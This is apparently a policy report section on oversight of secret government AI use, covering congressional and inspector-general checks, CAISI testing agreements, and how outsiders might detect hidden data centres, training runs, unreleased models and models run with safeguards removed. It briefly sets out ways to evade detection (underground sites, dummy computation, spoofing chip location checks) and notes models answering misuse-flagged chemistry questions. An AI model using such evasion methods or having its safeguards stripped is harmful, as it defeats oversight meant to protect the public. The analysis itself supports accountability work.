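At the federal level, six companies made voluntary promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes internal controls that apply during training as well as deployment, so the Accord should cover models before release. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*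 (2026). The auditors might learn a good deal about internal deployment, but no law obliges them to tell the public, and no agency can fine a company that breaks its promises.

### Who can check the agencies?

Security agencies are exempt from much AI law, but they still answer to Congress, inspectors general and courts. How much each can see varies.

| Check | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
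| Intelligence and armed services committees | Classified programmes, budgets and briefings | Members rely heavily on what agencies tell them and can rarely discuss it in public |
| Inspectors general | An agency's records and staff, including classified work | Some agency heads can stop an inquiry on security grounds if they tell Congress, and the president can remove the inspector |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance court | Surveillance procedures, applications and reported violations | It hears mainly from the government and covers only some kinds of surveillance |
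| Ordinary courts | Evidence in cases that people bring | Someone must know about the harm, and the government can withhold state secrets |
| Contract officials and government auditors | Contracts, payments and some test results | Classified work and special types of contract get less scrutiny |

Congressional committees can see the most, since the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". Senator Warner knew about the Mythos exercise because the head of the NSA had told him. But a committee can't ask how a custom-trained model performs if it doesn't know the model exists. Its members also need technical help to judge an agency's claims, and they can't send classified results to an outside laboratory without permission.

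Inspectors general can examine individual cases in more detail, but their independence has limits. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law governing their removal but did not reinstate them.

Procurement rules can reveal who sold what to whom. But in 2025 the Pentagon made its first large agreements with frontier developers under a special authority for prototypes, which is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Lawsuits can also reveal a lot of detail, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows, but few suppliers want to sue an important customer.

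The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, adds some oversight of the Pentagon. It requires a common framework for assessing AI models and sets up a committee on the most advanced AI, and the committee must report to Congress. Legislators could learn from these what AI the Pentagon has and how well it works, but the act gives the public no access to that information. Congress had not settled the 2027 act by early October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

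The Pentagon has also begun to require some records of AI use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September, teams that write software with AI have had to record the models, versions and important datasets they use. An inspector could use these records to learn which models an agency relies on. Suppliers must also let officials audit how staff use their services. The rules cover software development, though, and exempt some classified and intelligence work.

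CAISI, the civilian body best placed to inform outsiders, has stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials say the White House recently asked its staff to report to the White House informally. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also reports that some people think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

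### Published criteria

Clear rules for choosing trusted partners would be the easiest reform. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations have access and that the criteria for choosing them are unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write criteria after public consultation. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, such as protecting a power grid. The proposal cites a CISA partnership, founded in 2021, that never published membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large companies, and CISA's advisers later asked for clearer rules.

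This would reveal little to an enemy, and Anthropic already publishes criteria for its own cyber tiers. But NIST doesn't choose the partners and could not enforce its criteria against the NSA. An inspector general could check each year whether the chosen partners met the criteria and report any unexplained exceptions to Congress.

The same proposal would have federally funded research centres test models against the classified benchmark, because the NSA now helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The NSA's director would keep the final decision. The centres depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of developers than of the Pentagon. The estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year thereafter.

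De Mooy also wants a public threshold so that developers know in advance whether to expect a review. Training compute is easy to measure, but the choice of threshold affects which models are covered. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is above Europe's threshold and below California's. Better training methods can also make a model dangerous without much more compute. A compute threshold would work as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can actually do.

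### Appeals and time limits

De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit on reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The developer would get written reasons, with secrets removed, and could appeal to another government authority. The president could create such an appeal by executive order, but another official would then judge a decision the president might personally care about.

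An independent court would be a stronger check, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to one. A judge with security clearance could examine the classified results even if the developer's staff could not. The court would have to act within days, since a developer that wins after six months may already have a newer model. If a test finds something alarming on the last day, a law could allow one short extension and require the government to justify it to the judge.

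Congress would have to pass a law to create any mandatory system, because no agency clearly has the authority to license models. If courts treated a model's software or answers as protected speech, that law would also need to set clear standards, ensure quick decisions and require the government to justify refusing a licence. OpenAI wants mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article notes that such tests would favour large, well-funded developers, including OpenAI.

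### Equal access and reports on unrestricted use

A rule that everyone must get a model at the same time would end trusted access and any head start it gives defenders. Narrower rules make more sense where a government could favour one side in a contest. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and shuts out the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but the order doesn't forbid it.

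Under American broadcasting law, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must generally offer the same opportunity to rival candidates, and the Federal Communications Commission enforces the rule. Congress could write a similar rule requiring developers that give one political campaign a restricted model to offer rival campaigns the same access. Courts would enforce it better than an agency answerable to the president, but they could act only if the rule also required developers to disclose which campaigns had access.

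Agencies would have to report unrestricted use themselves, because a developer can't see what happens on a classified network. Each agency could tell the intelligence or armed services committees which models it runs with reduced safeguards, what it uses them for, and when they cause harm or exceed their instructions. Inspectors general could compare those reports with contracts and system logs. The public could get yearly totals, as De Mooy suggests for reviews under the order, with little risk to security.

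Developers could keep a matching list of every unrestricted or custom-trained version they deliver. If the list contained 12 models and the agency had reported nine, an inspector would know to ask about the other three. If the agency refused to explain the difference, the committees could withhold money from the programme. Models that an agency built itself, or adapted from open weights, wouldn't be on any developer's list.

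## Can outsiders detect a capability that is kept secret?

Outsiders can usually find a large data centre, but they can seldom tell what its computers are doing. They might look for a large data centre, a large training run, an unreleased model, or a known model being run without its safeguards. Each usually leaves fewer physical traces than the one before. But a leak from one employee can reveal an unreleased model even if nobody noticed its training run.

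### Looking for data centres

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* describes how staff find them. They usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, then study satellite images and any building permits they can find. In Madison County, Mississippi, they spotted freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings as Amazon's because they resembled those at a site they already knew in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

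Analysts can also use the cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much power the computers use. They count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove and convert the total into power. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Some early mistakes were larger. Analysts who misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

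On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Much of the rest is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites, mostly in the United States, and many sites under 100 megawatts attract little attention. Some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

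Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. They cite a test in which a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power, without cooling | What an observer sees from above |
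|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

If a state secretly installed 100,000 chips, each using roughly 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, they would draw about 150 MW, as much as about 125,000 American homes. The site would need a substation and a lot of cooling, so satellite analysts would have a good chance of finding it if its owner did nothing to hide it.

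An owner could try to hide a data center by building it underground or inside an existing factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as another hiding place but says it is unclear whether anyone could build there at the scale frontier training needs.

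### Power, heat and company claims

Electricity records can help, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops don't. But some other businesses also draw steady power, including cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the country, the largest of which can draw up to 500 MW. From electricity records alone, an observer could mistake the 150 MW project for one of them. A foreign observer would also need the local power company's help, or a spy inside it, to get the records.

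*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data centre may stand out in infrared images, which show heat, because its temperature changes little over the day. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Texas and said the image revealed activity inside. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such images, and a picture of a known site doesn't establish how well the method would find an unknown one.

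Ordinary satellite pictures show the construction of a data centre better than its use, and they can also expose false claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. The company announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations. At xAI's site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for only 15. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones.

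### Following the chips and the people

An observer can also start from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would put a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but some leading developers use fewer chips than that.

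New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on chip tracking to enforce limits on AI training. Its proposed agreement would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites could not detect a cluster that small, so inspectors would have to know where the chips went before anyone hid them.

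Location checks could show whether a chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer for it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering. The US government could require these checks on chips it lets companies export, but it is unlikely to let foreigners run them on its own classified machines.

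What researchers publish and where they work can provide another clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI today, since companies already publish little for commercial reasons. It would be more suspicious if a group of well-known researchers all left for an unnamed employer near a military base.

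Intelligence agencies can also look for secret capabilities by intercepting messages, breaking into suppliers' computers and recruiting insiders. The public cannot use these methods, so a rival state may know a lot about a secret project that the citizens paying for it have never heard of.

### What a training run looks like from outside

Observers who have found a data centre can calculate how large a model it could train. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, they complete about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, almost five times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. But the chips could have been used to answer customers' questions for some or all of that time.

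Power use may help outsiders detect a large training run. Thousands of chips work in step during such a run, so their power use can rise and fall together, while customer demand follows the working day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power measurements could help distinguish training from serving customers, but an inspector would probably need instruments inside the building to take them. An operator could also disguise the pattern with useless calculations or spread the training over several sites. Even Epoch AI often can't find out which company is using a site, because cloud companies keep many of their rental contracts secret.

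Further training of an existing model is much easier to hide. Suppose an agency uses 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips for two weeks to train a model on its secret files. Those chips draw 1.5 MW, or 1% of the site's power. If they would otherwise have been doing other work, the site's total power use doesn't change. An estimate of 150 MW from counting fans, with an error of a factor of 1.4, gives a range of 107 to 210 MW, which is too wide to reveal the extra training.

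Inspectors could detect much more with the owner's cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special monitoring hardware in data centres and build another data centre that both sides trust, where they could check results without revealing the underlying data. This could work between rivals who have signed an agreement, but it wouldn't expose a project at a site its owner never declared.

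### Do weak signals add up?

Suppose satellite images, chip records and human sources each have a 20% chance of revealing a secret project in any given year. If *n* independent signals each have a yearly chance *p*, the chance that at least one reveals the project within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

If outsiders have a 20% chance each year of detecting each of three independent signals, their chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, in one year and 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, in three years. At these rates, secrecy looks hopeless in the long run.

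The signals are unlikely to be independent. A state that buries a data centre to hide it will also buy the chips through front companies and vet the staff, which weakens all three signals together. A detection method that failed last year will often fail again this year for the same reason.

Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, and each signal has a 40% yearly chance of exposing any given one, while the other half are so well hidden that no signal would ever expose them. The average chance is still 20% per signal. But observers would detect only 39% of projects in one year and just under 50% in three, and waiting longer would reveal almost no more.

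Signals can also strengthen one another. Analysts can use a rumour to decide where to point a satellite, much as Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from a New York Times article. But if a false rumour starts the search, several later reports may merely repeat it. Analysts must also investigate false alarms. If they watch 1,000 large data centres and wrongly suspect 2% of them each year, they will have 20 harmless sites to check.

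### Unreleased models and missing safeguards

A developer can use a finished model internally on the same chips that run its public models, so satellite images and electricity records can't reveal this. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, hints from staff or the developer's own announcements.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimates in *Under the Radar* that in early 2026 the leading developers' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of their public ones. It also mentions reports that a successor to Mythos 5 finished training in late June. If this was Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had it for more than two months before releasing it in September. The institute adds that the government knows little about Safe Superintelligence, which is led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and has never released a model.

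Removing a known model's safeguards leaves even less evidence. Switching off an external filter only requires changing settings, with no new chips or training. Training away a model's refusals takes some computing power, but too little to stand out from normal use. Testing the public version doesn't show outsiders how the agency's version behaves. On a classified network, even the developer can't see what users ask.

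The known cases became public mostly because somebody chose to disclose them or had to explain them in court. Anthropic announced how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ, and its lawsuit revealed details about Claude Gov. After an attack, investigators might find a clue if they recovered text or code that the public model refuses to write, but they would still have to rule out a jailbreak or a retrained open-weight model.

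### Who could tell the public?

**Outside testers** can test an unreleased model if its developer gives it to them, and they may get a version without safeguards. But they can't test a model they don't know exists. RUSI says evaluators and developers have no shared definition of adequate access. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should provide "appropriate access", but the code doesn't explain what that means. RUSI also says developers hesitate to share models with the EU's AI Office because it is also their regulator.

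**Reporting duties** could make companies disclose models that testers would otherwise miss. The America First Policy Institute points out that early access under Executive Order 14409 covers models that developers plan to release to others. It offers three ways to close the gap:

- The government could interpret its voluntary framework as covering internal models too.
- The president could require top companies to submit a qualifying model as soon as it matched or exceeded the best they already had.
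- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including test scores and the computing power they devote to using them.

Monthly reports would be the least disruptive, since a model can set a new company record many times during its development. The government would still need a way to check the reports, such as comparing them with data-centre records. All three options would inform the government but not the public. If the NSA got access to more models that nobody else knew about, the gap between the state and its citizens could grow.

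**Whistleblowers** can report all four kinds of secret, including missing safeguards. They can also explain what a model is for, which physical evidence rarely shows. But few people may know about a custom-trained model, and those who work on classified projects risk prison if they go to the press. US law lets intelligence staff and contractors take urgent concerns to an inspector general or to Congress. This route protects secrets better than a leak does, but it depends on officials acting on the complaint. Outsiders who read a leak also need a way to verify it.

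**Procurement records** can show that an agency bought a model, a large electrical transformer or thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using the records of data-centre suppliers, because a hidden site needs many specialised parts besides chips. Contracts might even mention that a model will refuse fewer requests or be trained on the customer's data. But classified contracts would not be public, and an agency may buy nothing new if it switches off a safeguard in software it already owns.

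**Evaluators inside companies** could see the most. With access to internal records, they could count the models in use, check which staff can run them without filters and compare training logs with the company's public statements. METR came fairly close to this when it estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, though Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version.

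The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) points out that their companies can still limit evaluators' access or stop using them. This puts evaluators in a weak position, because they could lose the job for asking an awkward question. US bank regulators have long placed examiners in the offices of the largest banks, and the banks can't dismiss them. A similar arrangement for AI would need a law or a contract that the developer couldn't easily end. Even then, evaluators at the company couldn't examine a model once it was on an agency's classified network, so the agency would need its own inspectors.

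### The US testing agreements

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. It had also renegotiated earlier agreements with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), officials could not block a release under these agreements, but their reviews might influence its timing.

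The government soon made this work less visible. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The report, which appears in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the order as part of a struggle over who would control testing. CAISI continued to test models internally.

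On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued that open results help American researchers and developers, and he credited CAISI with warning businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He objected to the loss of public information but not to classified testing, since he supported a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with CAISI.

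Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed regular publication, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

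Some information has still come out. CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which was released in July, after the reported order. Kelley's (2026) *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes a separate platform that NIST announced for grading models in selected areas. Scale AI has also published a chemistry test developed with CAISI, along with results for about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and often answered even when they identified the information as open to misuse.

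None of these replaces regular government reports on the strongest American models. The public has learned more about Mythos from Britain's government testers than from America's.

### What could the government publish safely?

There are sometimes good reasons to keep a capability secret. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of power-grid controller might lead criminals to try the same attack before utilities install a fix. Naming the networks on which an agency uses the model could expose an operation. Foreign spies might also use a detailed account of an unreleased model's abilities to decide which weights are worth stealing.

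People can't judge whether a government or company has too much power if they don't know what it can do. Scientists can't correct bad tests they never see, and hospitals need some warning of the attacks they may soon face. Secrecy can also protect an agency from embarrassment. Officials should therefore have to explain what harm a particular disclosure would cause, instead of treating everything about a model as equally sensitive. They could often reveal that a model has reached a certain level of ability without revealing how to use that ability or where an agency has used it.

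| Form of disclosure | Who learns what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Everyone gets the details after a repair or a fixed period | The agency may keep extending the delay |
| Aggregate | Everyone gets totals or ranges | One serious case can disappear in a total |
| Cleared | Legislators, judges or vetted experts get the details now | They can't tell the public what they found |

Delaying publication makes sense for software flaws, because they become less dangerous once most users have installed a fix. Security researchers already often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. For a model's general abilities, publication could come after the model's release or after a set number of months, whichever is sooner. An agency that wants a longer delay should have to persuade someone outside the agency.

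Publishing totals is a good way to disclose routine use of AI. The US government already publishes the yearly number of foreign surveillance targets under Section 702 without naming them. It could also publish how many models each agency runs with reduced safeguards, how many it has trained on secret data and how many serious incidents these models have caused. If an agency had only one such model, a range such as "one to five" would reveal less than the exact number. NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations shows that officials can disclose a total without describing each model.

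*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publicly share information on how far AI is automating their own research, so that outside experts can study the trends and risks. Some developers will object that even general information helps competitors, as Anthropic argued about the evidence METR examined. But a company could publish the measured speed-up and its margin of error while keeping the methods behind it private.

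Freedom-of-information requests can force agencies to release some records, but the agencies may black out whatever they consider sensitive. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the secret framework for testing frontier models, sued to get it, and received 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) describes the result as "very partly" revealing.

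Details of current operations may have to stay secret for years. In the meantime, inspectors with security clearances could check them, provided that they can choose which systems to examine and can tell the public when an agency refuses them access. They could report the refusal without naming the system or describing the operation.
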